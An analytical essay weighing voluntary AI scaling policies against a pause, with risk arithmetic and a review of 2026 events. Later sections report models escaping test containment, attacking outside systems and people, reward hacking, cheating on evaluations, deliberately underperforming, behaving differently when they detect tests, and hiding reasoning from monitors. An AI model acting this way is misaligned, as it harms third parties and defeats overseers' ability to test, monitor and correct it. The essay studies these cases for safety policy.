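If *b′* is this higher risk, the left side of the condition becomes (1 − *r*) × [*a*(*b* − *s*) − (1 − *a*)(*b′* − *b*)]. With a 30% chance that good policies take hold, failed policies would have to add about 3.9 points of risk to cancel the benefit. With a 5% chance, less than half a point would be enough, because the world would get the false reassurance without the protection 95% of the time.

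This is why the table includes a negative figure. In that case, promoting the policies is a mistake even if a pause is impossible, unless it also makes a pause slightly more likely. The usual defence of the policies, that a pause isn't going to happen, would then fail.

Christiano saw part of this danger and worried that the word "responsible" could give a false sense of security. He also thought it significantly better for a company to have a policy than not to have one, which in effect assumes that *b′* is no higher than *b*. That assumption is reasonable for a policy like Anthropic's first one, which named test results and consequences that outsiders could criticise, but less reasonable for a vague document that a company publishes because its competitors have one.

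### Doing both

The comparison so far has been between campaigning only for a pause and promoting policies, but Christiano promoted policies and also said that a pause would be safer. If saying so keeps officials from mistaking the policies for a solution, it keeps *r* close to *q* and *b′* close to *b*. It could also discourage companies and so lower *a*, but Anthropic didn't abandon its policy when he called a pause safer. The dispute about candour is over how prominently he should have said this.

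The choice also looks different for one person than for a whole movement, because no individual can add 28 points to the chance of a pause or of good policies. An individual's choice depends on how far a year of their work would move each probability. On the illustrative numbers, one extra point on the chance of good policies is worth about 1.3 points on the chance of a pause if *a* is already 30%, and slightly less than one point if *a* is 5%.

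Christiano had helped to design the policies, so he could probably do much more for them than for a public campaign. Someone with a large audience and no technical background might be able to do much more for the campaign, and the two could do different things while agreeing completely about the risk. Karnofsky's view that at least someone should be trying to win a pause is consistent with this. He also thought that people would learn by trying how far the public can be mobilised and which partial victories are likely. That would give everyone a better estimate of *q*.

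This defence applies only to Christiano's own choice of work. Discouraging others from campaigning for a pause would need separate evidence that such campaigns do harm.

### Helping companies do what the world should not do

Even if the practical test comes out in Christiano's favour, some people would still object to the arrangement. They say that if further scaling is reckless, nobody can do it responsibly, and a person who thinks the world should stop should not help companies to continue.

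The best case for Christiano's support of voluntary scaling policies, given his preference for a pause, is that his help could make people safer if AI development will continue either way. An engineer who thinks a chemical plant should never have opened next to a town could help the owner with the safety valves for the same reason. If the plant will run regardless, refusing would spare the engineer any involvement but leave the town in more danger. The residents would probably be angry to learn that someone could have made the plant ten times safer and declined on principle. The case is somewhat stronger because Christiano's help was mostly about how to detect danger and when to stop.

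The best objection to holding both positions is that supporting voluntary scaling policies may make a pause less likely. Christiano's reputation could plausibly reassure governents enough that they stop asking whether AI companies should be building more powerful systems at all, and the companies would then keep building them. In that case his support would have added to the danger, however good the policies were. This was especially plausible while he held a seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

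Lawford-Smith's account of feasibility shows who can use the first argument. She counts other people's unwillingness as part of a person's circumstances, but not the person's own unwillingness. Otherwise anyone could escape an obligation by not wanting to meet it. For example, letting North Koreans leave is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un, but taking them in is much less feasible for Australia while he refuses.

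Christiano could not stop AI development, so he could reasonably take the reluctance of companies and governments as given, but a company can't do the same with its own reluctance. Anthropic could not bring about a global pause, but it could stop its own training runs, and if it chose not to, it needed a better reason than that a pause was unrealistic. The usual reason is the argument from counterfactual risk, which has its own weaknesses. A government has even less excuse, because it could stop every developer in its territory. When an official repeats Christiano's public forecast that a pause is unlikely, they are partly describing a decision that is theirs to make.

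The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) discusses a case that raises a further complication about promises. A student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job. If the professor declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but never writes them, the student gets no job. The professor could write the comments but would not do so after agreeing.

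Possibilists think the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing the professor could do, while actualists think the professor ought to decline, because of what would actually happen after agreeing. A company deciding whether to publish a scaling policy is in a similar position. It could promise to stop at a dangerous capability and keep the promise, which might be the best result. It could promise nothing, and the public would then turn to the government and perhaps get clumsy rules. Or it could promise, persuade the government to wait, and then change the promise when it became expensive.

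Philosophers disagree about what the professor should do, but it is easier to advise the student, who should not rely on a professor who won't read the paper. Christiano's position was closer to the adviser's, since he was recommending that the public put some trust in what other people would do. He therefore had to consider whether companies would keep their policies, not just whether they could. His insistence on outside scrutiny and eventual regulation shows that he understood this, although he supported Anthropic's first policy before either was in place.

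Giving a company second-best advice does not excuse it from doing what is best. Someone can tell a reckless driver to wear a seat belt and still think the driver should get off the road. Christiano maintained this distinction when he questioned the name "responsible scaling". He would have abandoned it if he had told companies that following a scaling policy entitled them to impose the remaining risk on everyone else.

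Someone who prefers a pause can be right to help companies with voluntary scaling policies, as long as the help lowers the total risk and they don't present it as permission to continue. Whether it lowers the risk depends on how much risk a good policy removes, and on whether companies adopt such policies and keep to them once they become expensive. It also depends on whether the policies lead governments to regulate sooner or to wait. If companies all sign weak policies and governments wait, Christiano's support for voluntary policies works against the pause he prefers, even though the two positions don't contradict each other.

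## Whether good scaling policies could cut the risk tenfold

The case for promoting scaling policies instead of a pause depends heavily on how much risk a good policy would remove. Christiano estimated "perhaps a 10x reduction" if developers effectively implemented a very good policy. He explained this estimate briefly in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, without giving a calculation. He expected stronger signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe. He thought realistic requirements for protective measures would then probably lead people either to manage the danger or to pause once the measures were clearly inadequate.

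### What the estimate assumes

For a policy to prevent a catastrophe in this way, signs of the danger have to appear early, tests have to detect them, and developers have to stop if their protections aren't good enough. The delay then has to be long enough for someone to solve the problem or find a way around it.

To cut the risk tenfold, a policy can fail in at most one case in ten. If all four steps have to succeed and each is equally reliable, each must succeed about 97.4% of the time, because 0.974⁴ is about 0.90. If each succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed in only 66% of cases, and the risk falls by a factor of 2.9. If each succeeds two-thirds of the time, the risk falls by a factor of about 1.25. So two people who both think a policy would usually work at every step can still disagree about whether it would remove most of the risk or very little of it.

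This arithmetic is a bit too pessimistic, because developers test more than once and may catch later what they missed earlier. Christiano also assumed one of the steps, that developers stop when they should, because his estimate is for a policy they carry out well. In a reply, he said the tenfold figure reflected the chance of getting good evidence, both of dangerous capabilities and of how hard alignment is, before a catastrophe. He thought almost all of the risk came from failing to manage dangers that had already appeared, and his estimate leaves out that kind of failure.

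Christiano's estimate of a tenfold cut also assumes international regulation, not voluntary policies alone. He thought such regulation would still take less political will than an immediate moratorium. A conditional pause would be much more feasible, in his view, if good safety standards already existed and there was significant evidence that models were dangerous and hard to align. He wrote that he did not know whether it would be feasible even then.

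One reader thought any such regulation was pointless without global policing, because China and others would continue in hidden or even mobile facilities, as some countries had done with nuclear weapons. Another replied that the comparison fails because China gains from building a nuclear weapon that works but gains nothing from building a dangerously misaligned AI. Its leaders would therefore have to be convinced that the danger is real even if only China continues, which might be no harder than convincing the United States or Britain. The first reader thought that only "a colossal but survivable AI scare" would produce the will to regulate effectively.

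### The argument over the figure

One commenter, apparently the forecaster Eli Lifland, called the tenfold claim "wild". The commenter thought the outcome depended mostly on how difficult alignment is, and that the effort required was unlikely to fall within the range people would make in fairly normal circumstances. Even if the tests worked almost perfectly, the commenter expected them to produce a pause of a few years at most, which would rarely change the outcome.

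For comparison, the commenter forecast that a strong international treaty, if it came into force, would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%, a factor of 1.2. In March 2026 the commenter added a note saying they no longer agreed with this forecast, but they didn't give a new number or say whether they had become more or less hopeful about treaties. The note covers only this forecast, so it isn't a concession on the tenfold figure.

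Christiano replied that very good policies would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult, because the conditions for resuming wouldn't be met. He also didn't think circumstances would be normal in a world that had paused a $10 trillion industry for years over safety concerns. He put the gap between low and high effort on safety at about a thousandfold. He thought developers could also very likely get several orders of magnitude more output from AI systems while using extreme but achievable caution. If people still couldn't solve the problem, he saw perhaps a 50% chance that they could hold off for many years, long enough for other technologies or new institutions to change the situation.

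The commenter first guessed that a thousandfold increase in effort had about a 5% chance of changing the outcome. The commenter later edited this to perhaps 20%, after realising that the lower figure partly reflected a separate belief that the small community worried about extinction would struggle to make much difference to anything. Christiano strongly disagreed with both the low estimate and the idea that a pause of many years would achieve little.

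A simple model shows how far apart they were. It covers only the cases in which a low level of effort would fail, and it assumes that the effort needed is equally likely to be anywhere from one to 10ᴺ times that level, on a logarithmic scale. A thousandfold increase then succeeds in 3/*N* of the cases. For that to be 20%, *N* has to be 15, and for 5% it has to be 60. Nobody could increase effort by a factor of 10¹⁵, so the commenter's view implies that in most of these cases, no achievable amount of this kind of work would be enough. For 90%, *N* has to be about 3.3, so a thousandfold increase would cover nearly the whole range.

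Christiano also allowed for people holding off, so extra effort alone didn't have to solve the problem in 90% of cases. If it solved the problem in 80% of cases and people managed to hold off in half of the rest, the total would be 90%, a tenfold cut in risk. With the commenter's 20% and the same chance of holding off, the total would be 60% and the risk would fall by a factor of 2.5. The ability to sustain a pause may matter more than the research done during it, at least for someone who shares the commenter's pessimism. This calculation counts holding off as safe, which is generous, since a pause lasting many years could still end badly.

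Christiano accepted that more than 10% of the risk might come from cases where developers would have to build AI in a qualitatively different way. If policies did nothing in those cases, a tenfold cut would be impossible. He answered that well-implemented policies might make some kinds of AI impractical to build, forcing developers to look for alternatives. That is plausible, but it would be hard to achieve with tests designed around the existing kind of AI.

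Part of the disagreement was about what "very good" meant. The commenter had taken it to mean about the 95th percentile of what people could realistically hope for. Christiano thought he was imagining a better policy than that, because he had in mind a level of political will comparable to what a moratorium would need. The commenter replied that the two might coincidentally be close.

The commenter also worried that some developers would make mistakes in their tests. Christiano argued that after the leading developers had stopped and spent years studying their systems, any developer that claimed it alone had solved safety would face extreme scrutiny. The commenter thought Christiano's standard of catching more than 90% of unsafe systems was too low, and noted that a higher standard requires a longer pause. A strict standard will also stop many safe systems, and governments would have to keep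 enforcing the pause while companies complained about those cases.

The commenter's general scepticism about large effects was a weaker argument. A third participant replied that strong regulation seems to have reduced some risks enormously, listing nuclear power, medicines and workplace safety. This participant cited Wikipedia for a rate of fatal workplace accidents about 17 times lower in the Netherlands than in the United States, but didn't know how much of the difference was due to regulation. The commenter accepted the point and crossed out the argument, but raised their estimate of the risk reduction only from a factor of about 1.15 (13% of the risk removed) to about 1.25 (20%). Their remaining reason was that AI is more complicated than these examples and that aligning superhuman systems might be enormously difficult. Another difference is that regulators of factories and medicines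 learned from a long series of accidents that killed relatively few people at a time.

Released models are another problem for the estimate. Christiano said a good policy would judge models by their dangerous capabilities, not their size, so it would catch a dangerous model before its developer published the weights. The commenter worried about models that are safe when published but become dangerous later, as people find better ways to fine-tune and use them. A pause on new training would not stop this, and nobody can recall weights already on thousands of computers.

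### Dangers outside the tests

A policy can only reduce the part of the risk that it covers. If it doesn't cover a share *u* of the risk, it can't cut the total by more than a factor of 1/*u*, however well it works on the rest. If it doesn't cover 5% of the risk, for example, it has to cut the other 95% about nineteenfold to cut the total tenfold.

Nobody knows how large *u* is, because it includes dangers that nobody has thought of. The commenter who raised these "unknown unknowns" with Christiano had made, or at least endorsed, a stricter demand under Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right*: developers should have strong evidence that no unforeseen problem could cause a catastrophe, not just that the best available methods found none. If this is too hard to estimate, they should pause until they can. The comment warned that companies would leave the issue out because they didn't understand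 it well enough to write a test for it, even though a lack of understanding doesn't mean there is no danger.

In the exchange with Christiano, the commenter compared safety work that fixes every known problem to training a model on its own test questions. Good results would then be weak evidence of safety against problems nobody had listed. The commenter wondered whether researchers should keep some known problems secret. If developers' safety measures also solved those problems, there would be more reason to trust the measures against unknown ones.

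Christiano replied that nobody can shift the burden of proof "by fiat". That is a fair point about what it takes to persuade governments and companies, but it doesn't make unknown dangers any smaller. Someone can accept that governments won't act on those dangers and conclude that the policies governments will accept would cut the risk by less than tenfold.

Hubinger hoped the tests of understanding in his plan could catch a danger that nobody had named, because developers would have to know a model well enough to tell if anything were wrong with it. But these tests didn't exist in 2023, and a commenter on his post argued that demanding tests before anyone has robust ones might do harm by making people think the field knows more than it does. Hubinger replied that concrete tests of capabilities, at least, were already possible. That is true, but capability tests can miss a danger that nobody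 has named.

Other harms fall outside the policies because the policies don't try to prevent them. A reader reminded Christiano of his 15% estimate for ways of ruining the future other than takeover or mass death, such as a permanent dystopia. The reader asked whether a good policy could cut these risks tenfold too and, if not, whether the claim was misleading.

Christiano conceded that he didn't think a scaling policy could address them, and added that very few AI policies would. They account for 15 points of the 46% total chance he gave of irreversibly ruining the future. If policies cut the other 31 points tenfold, to 3.1, the total is 18.1%, so the overall risk falls by a factor of about 2.5. Even eliminating those 31 points would only cut the total to about a third. The tenfold figure makes sense as an estimate for catastrophes such as takeover, and Christiano could have avoided the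 objection by saying so in the post.

Christiano doubted that a pause would do much better on these harms. It would slow technological change, but he wasn't sure that people were getting better prepared at an appreciable rate. He expected the random political and social effects of a delay to matter more than the thinking of the few people who cared. The reader answered that the idea of preparing could spread if a pause gave it time, as digital money based on cryptography had spread after years of obscurity when Bitcoin appeared. If Christiano was right, the 15% is a reason to lower the estimate for policies but not to prefer a pause.

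### Whether warnings have come in time

Events up to December 2026 support the first assumption, that signs of danger appear before a catastrophe. In July 2026, models that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing for hacking ability took actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) judged the incident serious, although it did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic had already disclosed other cases in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. At OpenAI, agents under test took over the computing cluster running their evaluation. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that this incident followed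 almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, although the agents had not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

This roughly fits Christiano's prediction that visible, survivable misbehaviour would come first. Some of the warnings came from tests and training, before anything went wrong outside them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the company's incidents partly to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in the reports it publishes with new models.

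Anthropic had also noticed during training that models were learning to exploit flaws in their tasks to get high scores. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026) reports that Anthropic undid three days of one model's training for this reason in February 2026, and in April froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it reviewed them. More than 10% of the tasks turned out to be exploitable, broken or badly configured. Anthropic then trained a model on 80 real tasks that it knew or believed to be exploitable. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment, attack other systems and rewrite its own scoring. It had behaved far less dangerously before that training. This is close to the kind of laboratory evidence Christiano had described to Patel in 2023, and it shows that developers can find a danger by looking for it.

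AI companies can also take a long time to notice a warning sign. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in from January 2026 that the company found only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records of model activity, had missed it. Anthropic came across the relevant records while collecting material for METR, then searched about 481 million records, chosen more widely, and found nothing else as bad. That is some reassurance about the past, but a policy that depends on early warning loses much of its value if a warning can go unnoticed for seven months. Outsiders are even less likely to hear of one promptly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, OpenAI acknowledged that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

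The assumption that tests detect danger has held up less well, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions such as lying or secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. But the models often speculated that they were being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed such thoughts from the models' written reasoning, and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

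Models that recognize a test can also behave worse in it. In a study that OpenAI published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, against 5% to 24% of the real ones, yet all six behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their behavior depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly, and 23% when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions.

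Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, but their result makes test awareness harder to correct for. The error can go in either direction, so developers can't just add a safety margin, as they could if models always behaved better in tests. They have to measure the error against real use, but a model that might cause a catastrophe is supposed to be tested before it is put to real use. Anthropic has found a growing effect in its own models. Using tools that read a model's internal state, it judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, its newest model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier ones. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

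These studies are about how models behave, whereas Christiano's estimate was mainly about detecting what they can do. Capability tests are more robust in one way, since a model can't pass a hard test by pretending, but it can fail one on purpose. Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that models might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on their own initiative or because someone told them to, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each and found that all five cheated, and that they admitted it less than half the time when asked (Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026)). An inflated score may cause an unnecessary pause, but a deliberately lowered one is worse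 because it gives developers no warning of a dangerous capability.

Developers can partly make up for weak tests by monitoring models in use, usually by having another AI system read their actions and written reasoning. This monitoring is also becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used AISI's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make monitoring possible. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers still can't guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, which makes the decline in monitoring more serious.

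Even an accurate observation of bad behaviour can fail as a warning if people explain it away. A model that attacks someone in a test may have reasoned that the victim was simulated, and its developer may conclude that it would behave well in reality. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model claims to think it is in a simulation.

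Someone also has to decide which test results are unacceptable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a critical review of Anthropic's tests of its newest model, agrees with the company that the model hadn't reached its next threshold for biological risk. But scores had risen modestly again, and the review asks what score would have been high enough. It calls these decisions mostly good but based on "vibes", and doubts that the method will identify the dangerous model in advance. Gradual increases are hard to handle with a policy based on thresholds, because no single increase looks like a clear reason to stop development.

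Safety tests are sometimes inconclusive. Testers of OpenAI's Astra model found that it recognised tests about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that they told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A standard that has to catch more than 90% of unsafe systems would almost certainly have to treat a system as unsafe when its tests are inconclusive. Inconclusive results will become more common as models get better at recognising tests, so a policy strict enough to achieve Christiano's tenfold cut will look more and more like an unconditional pause.

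By November 2026, Christiano himself had come to doubt that anyone would notice the signs in time. He told Patel in an interview that month that risk assessment and governance were probably "not mature enough to notice when things are starting to go off the rails", according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). This is consistent with his 2023 estimate, which assumed very good policies under international regulation, because the world had neither. But he now saw a severe risk within six to twelve months. On that timescale, a delay like the seven months Anthropic took to find its January incident could use up most of the time an early warning is supposed to provide.

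## Whether the voluntary policies held and led to binding rules

Christiano expected a policy like Anthropic's to make a pause more likely when protections weren't ready, and company policies to make regulation easier. By December 2026 there was enough history to check both forecasts, though the order of events is often easier to establish than their causes.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

The safety levels in Anthropic's first policy "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise stayed in the policy through revisions in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance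 research organisation.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger, under which reaching a threshold without adequate safety meant stopping, to more flexible responses. A board member wrote that this was better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

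Anthropic mostly cited the actions of others to explain the decision. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had to choose between stopping and falling behind. It didn't invoke the 2023 policy's exception for reckless rivals, and it acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Its complaint about regulation came less than two months after California's frontier AI law took effect, so Anthropic evidently didn't think a law like that would restrain its competitors enough.

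The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI lab's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

The accusation is unfair in a narrow sense, because the policy had always allowed Anthropic to change the rules with its board's approval. But Christiano's argument depended on the promise holding when it became inconvenient, and the promise lasted 29 months. He had said that board approval wasn't enough, which now looks like his most important criticism.

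Publicity was the part of the design that worked. Anthropic lists every version of the policy on its website, including three further revisions from April and May 2026, and marks the changes in most versions. METR had wanted outsiders to notice if a company rewrote its policy in a hurry. Outsiders noticed this rewrite at once, but that didn't stop it.

In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, meaning progress that speeds up because AI does more of the research. The threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current models. METR had hoped for this kind of early declaration, but Anthropic's policy no longer contained an automatic stop by then, so meeting the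 threshold did not automatically require the company to stop.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 anyway. A published trigger helped to cause only one of these pauses.

OpenAI's equivalent of a scaling policy, its *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. For hacking, OpenAI defines this level as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in its unreleased model Astra and would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

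Eleven days later the company disclosed a broader slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Many Astra workloads remained stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

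OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to both the evidence about Astra and an incident in July, when models under test broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Immediately after that incident, OpenAI had paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The incident caused that emergency shutdown, and a published trigger caused the restrictions on Astra, but OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effects of the two on the two-week pause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

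This is the best evidence that a company policy can do what Christiano hoped. OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule the danger out, and it accepted new monitoring that it estimated would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the models covered. Forlini writes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical threshold. The framework's wording is slightly weaker. It requires safeguards, and development has to stop only while they are missing, as some were in August.

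But OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework. Most of the document dated back to 2023, when many of the dangers in it were still hypothetical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted a broader approach than the current version, so the rewrite may well make the rules stricter. But a company that can change its rules within weeks can also loosen them, as Anthropic had done in February.

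Anthropic took the opposite position that month, saying on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. By 2 September it had revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, because of two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the British government's hacking test (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Six months earlier, Anthropic had deleted the rule that might have required a pause.

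Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks (pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text). The company said the decision was independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company told Axios the delay was meant to strengthen safety. By the company's account, then, its leaders used their own judgement, and no published threshold prompted the delay.

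OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October had a much clearer cause. On 20 September a research model in training, which was supposed to be offline, found a gap in the internet address filter and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

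Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a procedure for this situation. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. The procedure failed, even though a rule for stopping one training run is far simpler than a rule for stopping a company.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools while it fixed the problem. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. OpenAI abandoned the run that had escaped and planned a new one. It also built a central control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

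During the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed a new rule requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Christiano had expected policies to come first and lead to pauses. Instead, an incident in September led to the pause, and both led to better rules.

All these pauses were short and partial. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety criteria, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Exame reports that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt.

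Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more encouraged. She argued that "pacing" means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, which is close to a conditional pause. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that market pressure would partly determine how long the companies took. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

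Christiano's forecast that companies would sometimes stop was therefore correct, but their written commitments only partly explain why they did. Anthropic paused without a rule that required it to. OpenAI had a rule, but its models had also just hacked another company, and it might have slowed down for that reason alone.

### From company policies to law

Christiano's other forecast, that company policies would help governments to regulate, has more evidence in its favour. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they had set. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, five months before that promise, and later cited it in a report on its progress towards the commitments made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits (OpenAI, 2025).

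Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments too. Its 2026 decision to stop promising a pause seems hard to reconcile with them, but they were voluntary and nobody could enforce them.

GovAI calls company frameworks a foundation for California's frontier AI law (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. This is roughly the path from company practice to law that METR and Christiano had described. GovAI's judgement supports the view that the frameworks helped lead to these laws, though legislators might have passed similar or stricter ones without them.

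California's law lets developers decide most of what goes into their frameworks. A company has to keep the promises in its framework, but it can comply without promising to stop development. Making these promises legally binding may encourage companies to make fewer of them.

Both leading companies now have separate documents for legal compliance. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice, which gives detailed guidelines for complying with the AI Act. It kept its voluntary Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two overlap, but the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the computing-power thresholds set in law.

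Anthropic likewise wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California alongside its scaling policy. Mowshowitz complains that the company is willing to make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". One reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a company can experiment more freely in a document that no court will enforce. But Christiano hoped that law would eventually make the voluntary promises binding, and here the law binds companies only to what they put in the legal version.

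States can also sue AI companies. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face hack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

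- technical and operational controls on the models
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

Under the accord, which is not a law, the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves. It does not create a common auditor or a single way of testing models.

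This is close to what critics of voluntary policies feared, because a president offered company promises where there might have been binding rules. It is weaker evidence that the promises prevented the rules. Trump opposed binding regulation anyway because he wanted to win the race against China. He could have opposed a law just as firmly, and signed nothing, if no company had ever published a safety policy.

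Public support for strict rules also seems to have stayed high. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes reduced that support most when every company joined. Yet after six of the largest AI companies had signed the accord, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours cited polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. Support might have been even higher without the accord, but it had little room to rise.

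The accord also had some practical effect. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and said their work supported its commitments under the accord. One of them, METR, would examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

A dispute in October showed how a federal law could undo some of the progress in the states. Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would have overridden some state laws. The draft also would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise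 enough".

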